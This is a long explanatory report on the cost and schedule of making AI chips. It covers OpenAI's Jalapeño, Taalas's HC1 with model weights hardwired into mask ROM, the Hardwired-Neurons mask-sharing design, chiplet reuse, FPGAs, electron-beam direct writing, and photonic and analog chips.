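Deployment had probably not begun by late November 2026. An AI-generated article on Sina Finance (2026), dated 21 November, describes the first small deployment as still to come. The source is weak, but it fits the rest of the schedule. B0 was still in the factory in late August, and processing takes three to four months, followed by packaging, so few finished chips could be ready before the end of the year.

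A chip usually takes two to three years to go from concept to first samples and another 12 to 18 months to reach production, according to an interview with a design-software vendor on SemiWiki. OpenAI got samples in just under two years, slightly faster than usual, but it will take about 18 months to go from samples to the bulk of its output, which is no faster than usual. Nvidia is quicker at this stage. It taped out its Rubin GPU in October 2025 and was starting to ship systems ten months later.

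If the nine-month design phase had taken 18 months, the whole path to the end of 2027 would have taken 43 months instead of 34. Halving the design time therefore shortens the project by only about a fifth, and design tools can't speed up the foundry's printing of the layers.

### What AI design tools have shown in silicon

OpenAI says its own models sped up parts of Jalapeño's design and optimisation. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI credits AI assistance with reducing the area of the vector units by 8% and that of the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic, by 10%. The company also told them that the new blocks were faster and used less power, but didn't specify the test conditions.

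The Sina Finance article, citing an OpenAI technical report from November 2026, gives slightly different savings of about 13% for the vector units and 10% for the matrix units. It also says that tests on silicon have confirmed the improvements, and that one redesigned multiplier is 15% smaller and takes one clock cycle instead of two. The 13% refers to the area of the logic gates alone, which may be why it is higher than the 8%.

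These are useful gains. If the matrix units filled half of an 840 mm² die, making them 10% smaller would free about 42 mm², nearly the area of an edge chip. The blocks work on a real 3nm chip, which is much better evidence than a simulation. The size of the improvement is less certain, because OpenAI presumably never manufactured the original blocks for comparison.

It is much harder to tell how much time AI saved. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Broadcom's reusable circuits probably helped too. Nobody can tell how much each factor contributed, because there is no similar project done without AI to compare with this one.

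In Siemens' 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants said they used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated. First-silicon success fell over the same period, so the survey offers no sign yet that AI is reducing respins. The tools may still be helping, since the chips also became harder to get right.

AI may save more time once the chip is back from the factory. OpenAI used Codex, its coding system, to write and tune much of the low-level software that runs models on Jalapeño. In some settings, throughput more than doubled in less than two weeks, with no change to the silicon. Shan and colleagues think OpenAI has brought up its software faster than Nvidia has for Rubin, even though Nvidia taped out a month earlier.

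## Changing a chip with only a few new masks

Engineers can use metal-only changes to repair a chip or to make different chips that share the same lower layers. Each new chip then needs only a few new masks instead of 60 or more. The Toronto start-up Taalas has used this approach to build a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, into the wiring of a chip.

### Structured ASICs

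A structured ASIC starts as a standard chip with its transistors, memory blocks and input-output circuits in place but part of its wiring missing. The seller pays once for the masks for these common layers. The foundry can process wafers up to that point and store them before any customer orders. When a design arrives, software determines how to wire the existing gates into the required circuit, and the mask shop makes masks only for the missing wiring layers. The foundry then finishes the stored wafers.

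This approach makes the chip larger and slower. The seller has to guess how much logic and memory customers will want, and whatever a design doesn't use is wasted silicon. Customers also can't move the gates closer together to suit their design, so signals travel along longer wires, which reduces speed and efficiency.

Several companies sold structured ASICs in the early 2000s, but full mask sets were still fairly cheap, at no more than $200,000 for 180nm. Suppose a structured version saved $150,000 on masks but needed $2.50 more silicon per chip. The extra silicon would cancel out the saving at 60,000 chips, so anyone who expected to sell more would buy a full set. Customers who needed only a few hundred chips could use programmable ones, which require no new masks. That left a narrow market for structured ASICs, and LSI Logic, one of the best-known sellers, dropped them in 2006.

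At 7nm, by contrast, saving $9 million on masks would pay for the same extra silicon on 3.6 million chips. Structured ASICs still haven't become common again, probably because the customer has to design and verify the logic either way, which costs more than the masks. The seller also has to find enough customers whose designs fit the same lower layers.

Language models largely avoid both problems. Two models with the same architecture need the same circuits and differ only in their weights, so the second needs hardly any new logic. *Taalas Specializes to Extremes for Extraordinary Token Speed* describes Taalas as borrowing ideas from the structured ASICs of the early 2000s to produce new tape-outs quickly.

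### Taalas's HC1

Taalas says its first chip, the HC1, measures 815 mm² and has 53 billion transistors. TSMC makes it on a 6nm process, a refinement of its 7nm process. The chip runs a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights.

An ordinary AI chip repeatedly fetches the weights from memory as it produces text, which limits its speed. The HC1 stores the weights beside the circuits that use them, in mask ROM, memory whose contents the masks fix during manufacture. Ljubisa Bajic, who co-founded and runs Taalas, says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it. Taalas keeps the method secret. The chip also has SRAM, an ordinary fast memory, for data that changes, such as the record of the conversation so far.

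Taalas advertises 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user. A tester for heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* got almost 16,000. An Nvidia H200 reaches about 230 per user by Nvidia's own figures, and Cerebras, another maker of fast inference chips, reaches 1,936. A GPU can serve many users at once, so the difference in total output is smaller than the difference in speed per user.

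The model on the chip is also slightly worse than the original because Taalas compressed the weights into a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, Bajic says in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. The second-generation platform, HC2, will use standard 4-bit numbers. Changing the number format requires a new platform because the format is built into the circuits, whereas new weights need only new wiring.

To put a different model on the HC1, Taalas changes two metal layers. The company says it can go from a model's weights to working cards in two months. At a day and a half per exposure, a wafer could go through at most 40 exposures in that time, even if making the masks, packaging the chips and assembling the cards took no time. A complete 6nm wafer needs more than 40, so the schedule probably depends on part-finished wafers kept at the foundry. Those wafers are a fairly safe investment because they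 can be used for whichever model a customer orders next.

Neither the company nor The Next Platform gives a price for the masks, but estimates for other chips allow a rough calculation. The first HC1 needed a full set, which should cost about as much as a 7nm set, or around $10 million. A later model needs two masks if each metal layer takes one, or four if the wires are fine enough to need two per layer. At up to $150,000 per optical mask, that comes to $300,000–600,000. If both layers needed EUV masks, they would cost up to $1 million. The masks for each later model therefore cost roughly 3–10% as much as the original set.

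Taalas had spent $30 million of the more than $200 million it had raised by the time it launched the HC1 in February 2026. It had 25 employees according to The Next Platform, or 24 according to Bajic. If the $30 million includes the first mask set, masks were about a third of the spending. The total is well below SemiAnalysis's figure of $50–75 million for start-ups with 7nm chips. Taalas avoided high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and it had much less software to write because the chip does only one job. But the HC1 is a demonstration product, and a commercial version might have cost more.

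On 6 August, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas, whose technology it plans to combine with its Instinct GPUs. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that the deal closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, and Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026) gives the same price. Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions Taalas still has to meet. The remaining $1.5 billion is 50 times what the company had spent by launch.

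### Putting a larger model in the wiring

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, worked out what it would take to do this with GPT-oss 120B, an OpenAI model with about 15 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B. They published a much more detailed design and budget than Taalas has, but they haven't made a chip.

Liu and colleagues first considered the direct method, which gives every weight its own small circuit that multiplies an input by that weight and adds the result to a running total. Each circuit takes a little over 200 transistors. A 5nm process fits about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre, so 120 billion weights would need about 176,000 mm² of silicon. At 858 mm² per exposure, that is more than 200 chips. Every chip holds different weights and therefore needs its own mask set. At the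 $30 million per set that they assume for 5nm, the masks would cost about $6 billion.

The $30 million figure is probably too high, since it is at the top of today's range for a 3nm mask set. Halving it would still leave a total cost of $3 billion.

Their alternative relies on the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 different values. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In GPT-oss, a typical neuron has 2,880 inputs, so the direct method needs 2,880 multiplications. But if many inputs share the same weight, the chip can add those inputs together first and multiply once:

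a·x₁ + a·x₂ + a·x₃ = a·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

Each neuron on the chip has 16 regions, one for each possible weight value. A wire carries each input to the region for its weight, where a counter adds up the inputs. The neuron then needs only 16 multiplications and one final sum. The routes of these wires store all the weights.

This saves money in two ways. The circuits take about a fifteenth of the area, so the model fits on 16 chips of 827 mm² each. And because the wires that hold the weights are in the upper metal layers, the 16 chips can share 60 of about 70 masks, including every EUV mask. The other ten are optical masks.

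The shared lower layers waste some silicon, as they do in any structured ASIC. Nobody knows in advance how many inputs each region will receive, so Liu and colleagues give every neuron 106 small counters with room for 32 inputs each. That is enough for any combination of weights, but the counters can take 3,392 inputs and the neuron has only 2,880, so about 15% of the counting capacity goes unused.

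Their mask budget follows a simple formula:

mask cost = shared masks + number of chips × number of models × custom masks per chip

The published totals imply that the shared masks cost about $27.7 million and each chip's own set of ten masks costs about $2.3 million. The masks for one model on 16 chips would therefore cost about $65 million, compared with $480 million for 16 complete sets. The table compares the design with the HC1.

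| | First model | Each later model |
|---|---|---|
| HC1 masks (8 billion weights, one chip) | About $10 million, estimated from 7nm prices | $0.3–1 million, estimated from mask prices |
| Hardwired-Neurons masks (120 billion weights, 16 chips) | $64.6 million | $36.9 million |
| Hardwired-Neurons total | $184 million | $44.3 million |

Sharing masks saves proportionally less when a model needs many chips. Switching to a new model costs at most a tenth of the original mask bill for the HC1, but more than half for the 16-chip design, because its 16 chips need 160 new masks.

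Liu and colleagues also estimate the first-time cost for other models, from $38 million for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to $462 million for Kimi-K2, which has a trillion. The lower figure is not far from the $30 million that Taalas spent on the HC1, which holds a model of the same size. The nodes and circuits differ, but the HC1 at least shows that the lower end of the range is realistic. It also shows that a real chip can hold weights very densely. At 200 transistors per weight, Llama 3.1 8B would need 1.6 trillion transistors, 30 times as many as the HC1 has.

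### What Liu and colleagues simulated

The area and power figures come from a detailed chip layout that passed the standard checks before tape-out. The speed figures come from simulators, one for a single chip and one for the links between the 16 chips. Liu and colleagues tested real hardware only for the competing systems, measuring an Nvidia H100 themselves and using Cerebras's system through its public cloud service.

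Their main result is that the 16 chips would produce 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times as many as one H100. The simulation assumes 216 conversations in progress at once. The H100 produced only 45 tokens a second, which seems very low for a GPU serving many users.

Liu and colleagues compare eight hardwired systems with 10,000 H100s, which would cost $530 million over three years, including electricity. With a new model every year, the hardwired systems would cost $275 million and produce 4.4 times as many tokens, making them 8.6 times as cost-effective. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each H100 produces 45 tokens a second. If each produced 450, about 4,400 H100s would match the eight systems and would cost $236 million, less than the hardwired systems.

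A company with more demand could make more hardwired systems from the same masks, and each extra one would be cheap. The design could therefore still pay off for a very large service, even with a fairer GPU figure. The paper's evidence isn't strong enough to show whether it would pay off for a service that needs only a few thousand GPUs.

Manufacturing faults are another uncertainty. A maker can switch off a faulty section of a GPU, but doing the same on a hardwired chip would remove part of the model. Liu and colleagues leave spare circuits and error correction for future work, so real chips might be bigger than the budget assumes, or fewer of them might work.

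### How long a model has to last

Unlike a GPU, a hardwired chip cannot run newer models, so its owner has to recover the cost of the new masks and the chips while the built-in model is still in demand.

If it takes two months to get from weights to working cards, the chip is useful for one month if its model is replaced three months after release, and for 22 months if the model lasts two years. The table shows how many H100s a hardwired system would have to replace in that time to pay for the new masks alone. It uses Liu and colleagues' estimate of about $1,470 a month per GPU and excludes the cost of the shared masks and the chips.

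| Model | New masks | Replaced after three months | Replaced after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, on HC1 | $1 million | 680 GPUs | 31 GPUs |
| 120 billion weights, on 16 chips | $36.9 million | 25,000 GPUs | 1,100 GPUs |
| 1 trillion weights, on about 133 chips | $310 million | 210,000 GPUs | 9,500 GPUs |

For a small model, the masks are affordable even in the three-month case. The discarded chips are a bigger problem, and cheaper masks don't reduce that loss. At the 7nm wafer price and yield used earlier, each good HC1 die costs about $320, so a company that makes more than about 3,000 of them spends more on silicon than on the $1 million of new masks. An order of 100,000 chips would contain $32 million of silicon, before packaging and boards, all of it obsolete after a month.

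Over two years, the same $32 million comes to less than $1.5 million a month. A company that uses one small model for a stable job, such as sorting documents or transcribing speech, could easily accept that. Old models stay useful for some purposes. Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*), so it was already 19 months old when the HC1 came out. Bajic admits that it isn't on the leading edge. Taalas chose it because it was small and openly available.

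The Next Platform argues that hardwired chips will get easier to justify because major releases are getting further apart and users become attached to particular models. It cites the complaints when OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5. But OpenAI moved them anyway, which also shows that a company may retire a model people still like. A company that orders hardwired chips for its own model at least decides when to retire it.

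A company could also run a new model on GPUs for the first few months, then order the masks to hardwire it only if demand lasts. AMD is in a good position to offer this because it sells GPUs as well.

### Models that don't fit on one chip

The table's trillion-weight row assumes that larger models fit on each chip as densely as GPT-oss does, at about 7.5 billion weights per chip. At that density, even the chips for a model that lasts two years have to replace thousands of GPUs to recover the cost of their masks. Almost no one could justify the masks for a model that lasts three months.

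Taalas says its next generation will hold 20 billion weights per chip, so a trillion weights would fit on 50 chips. If each chip needs $0.3–1 million of new masks, an update would cost $15–50 million instead of $310 million. That would pay for about 460 to 1,500 GPUs over 22 months. The update would cost less partly because the chips are denser and partly because Taalas changes two metal layers, while Liu and colleagues change ten masks. If Taalas can keep to two layers at that density, hardwiring a very large model is plausible for a big company. So far, only the 8-billion-weight chip has public test results. At launch, Taalas planned to deploy a frontier model on the new platform in winter.

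The chips would work in sequence, each handling part of the model and passing its results to the next. The Next Platform guesses that DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, would take about 35 cards. Little data has to pass between the cards, so they can exchange it over PCI Express, the standard connection inside a server. But each card would be a different product with its own masks. The owner would need spares of every type, and a shortage of any one type would hold up complete systems.

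Paresh Kharya, who is in charge of products at Taalas, says that training a model costs about 100 times as much as customising the chip for it in reasonable volumes. If a model costs $1 billion to train, that puts the chips at about $10 million, which is believable for a small order. The comparison is of limited use, because the company has to pay for training whichever chips it uses. The hardwired chips are worth buying if they save more on running the model than they cost.

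### Adapters

A hardwired model can still change a little. Taalas supports low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour without touching the original ones. Suppose one layer of a model has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, called W. An adapter adds the product of two much thinner tables:

new weights = W + B × A

If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the adapter contains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The chip runs the input through the wired weights and the adapter separately, then adds the two results, so it never has to calculate the new weights. The adapter is small enough to fit in the chip's SRAM, where the owner can replace it with a software update.

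This helps when the model is basically good enough but needs to learn a company's terminology, follow a different format or stop making a particular mistake. A customer could improve the same chip several times during its life at almost no cost, and different users could have different adapters. An adapter might also recover some of the quality that the HC1 loses through its 3-bit weights.

An adapter can't turn an old model into a new one. A successor may have more layers, a different architecture or far more knowledge, none of which fits into less than 1% of the weights. Adapters also share SRAM with the record of the conversation, so a large adapter leaves less room for long documents. Liu and colleagues list adapters as future work, so their cost estimates don't include the extra memory and circuits.

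In the three-month case, adapters would help only if the replacement was a minor update that an adapter could imitate. They are more useful in the two-year case, where the company has chosen a model for a stable job and mainly needs to keep it up to date.

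## Reusing silicon and printing without masks

Taalas shares most of its masks between chips. A company can also use the same finished die in several products, buy a programmable chip and pay for no masks, or have a machine draw the circuit directly onto the wafer. For a large AI accelerator, only using the same die in several products helps much.

### One mask set for several products

A chiplet is a small die designed to be joined with others in one package. Each kind of chiplet has its own mask set, so a company can redesign one and keep making the others with its existing masks.

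A company saves most when it builds all its products from copies of a single die. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022), a cost model from Tsinghua University, considers three products that use one, two and four copies of a 200 mm² die at 7nm, with 500,000 units made of each. For the largest product, reusing the die cuts the fixed cost of the silicon by nearly three quarters compared with designing one big die.

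Copies of the same die can go into different kinds of package. In *DCRA*, Orenes-Vera, Tureci and colleagues (2023) propose a die for searching large networks of data. Packing the copies close together gives the fastest answers, while stacking memory between them gets more work per dollar. The designers can choose between the two packages after the foundry has made the silicon.

Identical dies suit only products that differ in size. For products that do different jobs, Feng and Ma put a common die in the centre of the package and different specialised dies around it. This saves less than half the fixed cost, because three designs must now be paid for. But the central die can use an older process if its circuits gain little from a new one. Making it at 14nm instead of 7nm lowers the total cost by more than 10%.

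### A worked example

Suppose a company plans several 7nm accelerators that share memory and input-output circuits but need different arithmetic units. It can design a complete chip for each product, or put the shared circuits on one die and make a new compute die for each product.

The new compute die is smaller than a complete chip, but its mask set costs just as much. Reusing the other die therefore saves money on design work but not on masks, and the first product needs two mask sets instead of one.

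Assume a mask set costs $10.5 million, as Jones estimates, and other fixed costs come to $50 million, split evenly between the two halves. A company that makes complete chips can reuse the code for the common half, but it has to lay out and verify that half again for each new chip, which we assume costs $10 million.

| | Complete chips | Reused die plus new die |
|---|---|---|
| First product | $60.5 million | $71 million |
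| Each later product | $45.5 million | $35.5 million |
| Total for two products | $106 million | $106.5 million |
| Total for four products | $197 million | $177.5 million |

The chiplets break even at about the second product and save 10% by the fourth. They also avoid some risk that the table leaves out, because the reused die has already worked in silicon and a respin is likely to involve only the new one.

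The cost of each unit hardly changes. If half of all 815 mm² dies are flawless, the silicon for one good chip costs about $320. Two half-size dies, each with 10% more area for the circuits that connect them, would cost about $258, because a defect ruins less silicon. Packaging uses up most of the $62 saved. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a 28nm language-model chip made of eight chiplets, estimates $35 for the silicon base that connects them, $12 for assembly and $6 for testing, or $53 in total. A package for a data-centre chip would cost more, though a chip that uses high-bandwidth memory incurs much of that expense anyway.

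The example also works only if each product sells in reasonable numbers. Graening and colleagues use CATCH to price a package with four equal dies, three already in mass production and one new. The new die is only a quarter of the silicon, but at low volumes the cost of the other three is almost negligible next to its fixed cost.

### When splitting a single chip pays

A company with only one product can't reuse a die across several, so splitting its chip has to save enough on wasted dies to cover the added cost. This works best for big dies on new processes. Feng and Ma estimate that defects account for more than half the manufacturing cost of an 800 mm² die at 5nm. At 14nm, where fewer dies fail, splitting the chip saves up to 35% through better yield. But packaging and the circuits connecting the dies then make up more than a quarter of the cost in a simple package, and more than half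 in one with a silicon interposer.

An interposer is a slab of silicon under the dies that carries the wires between them. *CarbonPATH* (2026), another cost model, prices it as one more chip on a 65nm process. It therefore needs its own masks, although a set at that node costs only hundreds of thousands of dollars. Attaching the dies can also fail. If each die has a 99% chance of bonding correctly, about 4% of packages with four dies fail, and everything in them is lost, including the working dies.

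Feng and Ma calculate that chiplets cut the cost of the dies in AMD's processors by up to half, but that packaging then made up 30% of the cost of a 16-core processor, which offset part of the saving.

The extra masks raise the threshold further. In Feng and Ma's analysis, splitting an 800 mm² system at 5nm into two different dies saves money only above about two million units, and smaller systems need even higher volumes. Few companies would order that many custom accelerators of one design, so for most of them a single die is cheaper if it fits within the reticle limit.

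A designer can avoid the second mask set by making the two halves identical. Graening and colleagues model an 800 mm² processor made of repeated cores, which can be divided into equal dies. Its fixed cost is about the same however many dies it has, so the best number depends on yield and assembly. They find that nine dies of 88 mm² are best at 3nm, and four of 200 mm² at 40nm. Feng and Ma think two or three dies are usually enough, probably because they assume fewer defects. They used 0.13 fatal defects per square centimetre for AMD's 7nm dies, while Graening and colleagues assume 0.35 at 3nm. AI accelerators suit this approach because their arithmetic units are repeated.

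Zhang and Shen (2026), in *NoP Generator*, wrote software that searches for the cheapest way to divide a chip and package it. They tried it on the GA100, the large 7nm die in Nvidia's A100, and let it select a different design for each production volume. Each cost per package in the table is the design's manufacturing cost plus its fixed cost divided by the number of units.

| Design chosen for | Fixed cost | 10,000 units | 1 million units | 100 million units |
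|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units | $51 million | $6,914 | $1,851 | $1,801 |
| 1 million units | $56 million | $7,380 | $1,792 | $1,736 |
| 100 million units | $174 million | $19,150 | $1,882 | $1,709 |

The low-volume design uses multiple copies of two small dies, one for computing at 6nm and one for memory at 28nm. The high-volume design costs over three times as much to develop but needs fewer bonds, so fewer packages fail. It becomes cheaper than the middle design only at about 4.2 million units, so a maker of custom accelerators should nearly always choose the design with the lower fixed cost.

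In the same model, Nvidia's single large die costs $2,308 per package at a million units, compared with $1,792 for the chiplets. Chiplets do better here than in Feng and Ma's analysis because Zhang and Shen use many copies of a few small dies instead of two large, different ones. About $321 of the $516 saving is fixed cost, which makes the saving less certain. The GA100 also consists largely of repeated blocks, so laying it out as one die may be cheaper than the model assumes. Zhang and Shen didn't model heat or power either, and their million-unit design has 36 dies, some stacked on others.

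### Buying chiplets from someone else

A company with only one product could still share the fixed cost if it bought its common dies from a supplier that sells them to many customers. It would then buy masks only for its own die.

The supplier may not need a large catalogue. In *Mozart*, Jin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) simulated 14nm accelerators for various neural networks, built from a pool of eight kinds of chiplet. Energy use was within 5% of what unlimited variety would allow, and energy multiplied by manufacturing cost was within 9%. In a scenario with 200 different networks to serve, fixed costs still made up most of the total cost at one to three million units, so a small pool is worth a slight loss of efficiency.

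TYLsemi, a start-up that launched in July 2026 with $43 million in funding, wants to sell such dies for AI chips. Its first products are one chiplet that connects a chip to the rest of the system and another that regulates its power. It also offers to design the customer's own die and manage production. TYLsemi (2026) claims that this cuts the time and cost of developing a custom AI chip by up to 50%. Wheatley (2026), in *Custom AI chip design startup TYLsemi launches with $43M in early-stage funding*, reports the claim as almost 50% off the cost in less than half the time, and puts the usual cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

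TYLsemi hasn't published a price or a comparison project, and the first samples are due in 2027, so nobody can check the claim yet. The claim is hard to believe if it covers the whole budget. Software is 43% of the IBS estimate for a 2nm chip, and a ready-made connection die does little to reduce it. To halve the total without cutting software costs, TYLsemi would have to cut everything else by 88%. Halving the cost of the hardware design alone is more plausible.

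Customers may also hesitate to depend on one young supplier. The UCIe standard defines how dies from different companies exchange data, but Arm, which licenses processor designs to much of the industry, says a true multi-vendor chiplet market is still a work in progress. Liability is presumably one obstacle, since a faulty purchased die can ruin a package that also contains the customer's own expensive die.

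### Chips that the customer configures

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) needs no new masks. AMD, Altera and a few others sell FPGAs as finished chips, and the buyer then configures each one with the circuit they want.

An FPGA consists mainly of lookup tables, which are tiny memories that stand in for logic gates. A table with two inputs stores four answers, one for each combination of 0s and 1s. It behaves like an AND gate if it stores 0, 0, 0 and 1, and like an OR gate if the owner changes the contents to 0, 1, 1 and 1. Many FPGAs use tables with six inputs, which store 64 answers each. Switches between the tables determine which output goes to which input.

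The engineer writes the design in the same kind of code as for a custom chip. Software turns it into a configuration file, which the FPGA loads when it starts. Preparing the file for a large design can take hours, but correcting a mistake takes a day's work instead of new masks and several months. The FPGA's seller paid for a mask set, but spreads the cost over all its customers.

The switches and tables take up much more room than fixed gates and wires. Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose of the University of Toronto measured the difference in 2007 on 90nm chips. Circuits made only of lookup tables took about 35 times as much silicon as the same circuits in a custom chip, ran three to four times slower and used about 14 times as much power for switching. Today's FPGAs contain many ready-made multipliers and memory blocks, which narrow the gap for neural networks. The gap may also be smaller for a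 small company, because it can buy an FPGA made on a more advanced node than it could afford for its own chip.

FPGAs have a high price per unit because they use extra silicon. Small ones cost a few dollars and the largest cost many thousands. Suppose an edge product could use either a $100 FPGA or a custom chip that costs $10 to make and has a fixed cost of $4.3 million, the figure Khazraee and colleagues give for their 28nm chip. The custom chip saves $90 per unit, so it breaks even after about 48,000 units. If the job needs a $1,000 FPGA, the custom chip breaks even after about 4,300.

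An FPGA therefore makes sense as the final product when a company sells a few hundred or a few thousand devices, as with some medical scanners and radio equipment. It also suits work that keeps changing. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, bases the case for a custom chip on a stable workload and high volume, because new model architectures can make a specialised design obsolete. The owner of an FPGA can load a new circuit instead. Large companies sometimes find FPGAs worthwhile too, and Microsoft has used them in its data centres for web search and neural networks. For language models, though, a GPU is usually a better choice than an FPGA, since it is also reprogrammable and does its arithmetic in fixed circuits.

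For a company that intends to make a large accelerator, the FPGA is only a prototype. The company has to split a big design across many FPGAs, which slows it down further. Like an emulator, the prototype helps engineers find logic errors and develop software, but it can't predict the final chip's speed, power use or yield. A start-up can also use it to show investors a working system before buying masks.

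### Drawing the circuit on the wafer

In maskless lithography, a machine draws the pattern directly into the light-sensitive or electron-sensitive film on the wafer. Electron beams produce the finest patterns. The machine steers the beam across the surface and switches it on and off. The pattern is stored as a file, so the designer can change it between wafers.

Mask shops also use electron beams, but they draw each pattern only once, on a mask that then prints thousands of wafers. A direct-write machine has to redraw the whole pattern on every wafer.

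The time it needs depends on how much electric charge the film requires:

writing time = charge per cm² × area written ÷ beam current

Suppose the film needs 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the pattern covers half of a 300 mm wafer, and the beam carries 100 nanoamperes. Writing one layer then takes about 29 hours, even without pauses to move the wafer. A 40-layer chip would need seven weeks of writing per wafer. A modern optical machine prints 200 to 300 wafers an hour.

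A stronger beam would write faster, but electrons repel each other, so packing more of them into one beam blurs the pattern. Engineers use more beams instead. The Dutch company Mapper designed a machine to process about one wafer an hour at nodes down to 28nm. In a published test, a prototype took just under an hour to write 100 small fields, which together cover only about 3.5% of a wafer. Mapper went bankrupt in 2018 and ASML took it over.

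The American company Multibeam now sells a different design, the new MBX. According to LaPedus in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*, the machine has about 18 miniature electron columns, each with a single beam, that write different parts of the wafer at once. It is ten times as productive as a single-beam machine, which would cut the 29 hours per layer in the example to about three. Matching one optical machine would still take hundreds of MBX machines.

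They could be fast enough for a few prototypes. At three hours per layer, a wafer with 40 layers needs five days of writing. If the machine cost $20 million, it would add about $500 an hour by Levinson's calculation, or $60,000 per wafer. A $300,000 mask set would become cheaper after about five wafers.

Resolution is another obstacle to using the MBX for AI chips. LaPedus reports that it can write features of 30 nm and below, compared with 38 nm for the best optical machines without multi-patterning and 13 nm for EUV. The MBX is therefore probably too coarse for the densest layers at 3nm, which need the most expensive masks. It could write the larger features of an advanced chip's upper wiring, but the masks for those layers are cheap.

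Multibeam is aiming at markets other than leading-edge processors. LaPedus lists advanced packaging, photonics, quantum computing and chip identification. The American foundry SkyWater has one of Multibeam's systems, and National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan has ordered an MBX for delivery in 2027. Direct writing suits identification codes because every chip needs a different pattern, which no mask can provide. A short code also covers very little of the chip, so it should be quick to write.

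A manufacturer can also use masks for most layers and an electron beam for the one that differs. eASIC, a maker of structured ASICs, has customised its chips by writing a single layer of vertical connections with an electron beam. Each customer's design needs no new masks, but every wafer must spend time under the beam, so the method suits small orders.

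## Photonic and analog AI chips compared with conventional logic

Some AI chips calculate with light or with continuously varying electric currents instead of digital logic. Their designers can use 20-year-old manufacturing processes, for which a whole mask set may cost less than one EUV mask. However, each prototype can take much longer to make, and a team will probably need more of them.

### Multiplying with light or current

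To multiply a neural network's inputs by its weights, a photonic chip can represent each input by the brightness of a light beam. A modulator lets through a fraction of each beam, set by the corresponding weight, and a detector adds up the light from all the beams.

An analog in-memory chip represents each input by a voltage and each weight by how well a memory cell conducts electricity (its conductance). The current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up where cells share a wire. The cells can be flash memory or memristors, which keep the resistance the chip sets.

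Photonic and analog AI chips cannot run a whole neural network using light or analog circuits alone. Both need digital circuits for the remaining steps, and converters to turn digital numbers into light or voltages and back.

### Cheap masks, unpredictable devices

The infrared light in photonic chips has a wavelength of roughly 400nm inside silicon, so the channels that guide it have to be several hundred nanometres wide, even on a 3nm process. The Israeli foundry Tower Semiconductor makes photonic chips at 180nm. A full 180nm mask set costs no more than $200,000, so three would cost at most $600,000. Photonic processes need some extra masks, but the total is still far less than the $20–30 million for one 3nm set.

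The devices on photonic and analog chips are harder to get right because small differences between them change the answer. In digital logic, small differences between transistors rarely matter because a gate only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1.

Take an interferometer, which splits a beam between two paths and recombines it. The output depends on how far the two halves are out of step:

phase difference = 2π × difference in refractive index × path length ÷ wavelength

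If one path of an interferometer is 1 nm too wide, its effective refractive index might change by 0.001. Over 100 microns, at a wavelength of 1.55 microns, that shifts the phase by 23 degrees. An interferometer set to pass 50% of the light would then pass about 30%, but an 8-bit result needs an accuracy of around 0.4%.

Engineers can correct an error like this without new masks by warming one path with a tiny heater. Lost light is harder to fix. If each of 30 devices in a beam's path loses 0.1 decibels more than the model predicted, the beam comes out with half the predicted power. The team then has to double the laser's power or redesign the chip.

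Simulation is also less reliable for analog chips. Krestinskaya, Fouda and colleagues (2026), in *In-Memory Computing Accelerators*, wrote software that searches millions of possible designs for one that can run several neural networks well. They say their simulator is good enough to rank designs but less accurate than detailed circuit simulation or measurements on real silicon. Before ordering masks, however, a team needs to know whether its chip will give correct answers.

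Photonic and analog chips also take longer to test. A digital tester touches all of a chip's electrical contacts at once. A photonic tester also has to line up optical fibres with the chip to within about a micron, and an analog tester may have to program and read back millions of cells.

All this makes extra attempts likely, but no survey seems to count them for photonic chips. There is some evidence for analog circuits, which were the second most common cause of respins in Siemens' 2022 survey.

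### Eight to ten months per prototype

Tower Semiconductor's *2026 MPW schedule* (2026) allows a direct comparison of photonic and ordinary chips, because one Californian plant makes both at 0.18 microns. Tower counts time from "tape-in", the day it receives the design.

| Process | Tape-in | Planned shipment | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency CMOS (CA18) | 26 August 2025 | 6 February 2026 | 164 |
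| Silicon photonics (PH18M) | 28 October 2025 | 22 June 2026 | 237 |
| Silicon photonics with built-in lasers (PH18DA) | 12 August 2025 | 12 June 2026 | 304 |

The basic photonic process takes 45% longer than the CMOS one, and the version with lasers, PH18DA, takes 85% longer. Silicon emits light very poorly, so PH18DA adds another semiconductor for the lasers, which probably explains most of the extra 67 days. The gap is sometimes narrower, as one of the 2026 CMOS runs takes 191 days.

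These plans can change a lot. In November 2025, Tower Semiconductor's *2026 MPW schedule* (2025) listed the same PH18DA run as shipping on 30 September 2026, 110 days later than the date now planned. The process seems to be getting faster, since Tower Semiconductor's *2025 MPW schedule* (2025) allowed 352 days for an earlier run.

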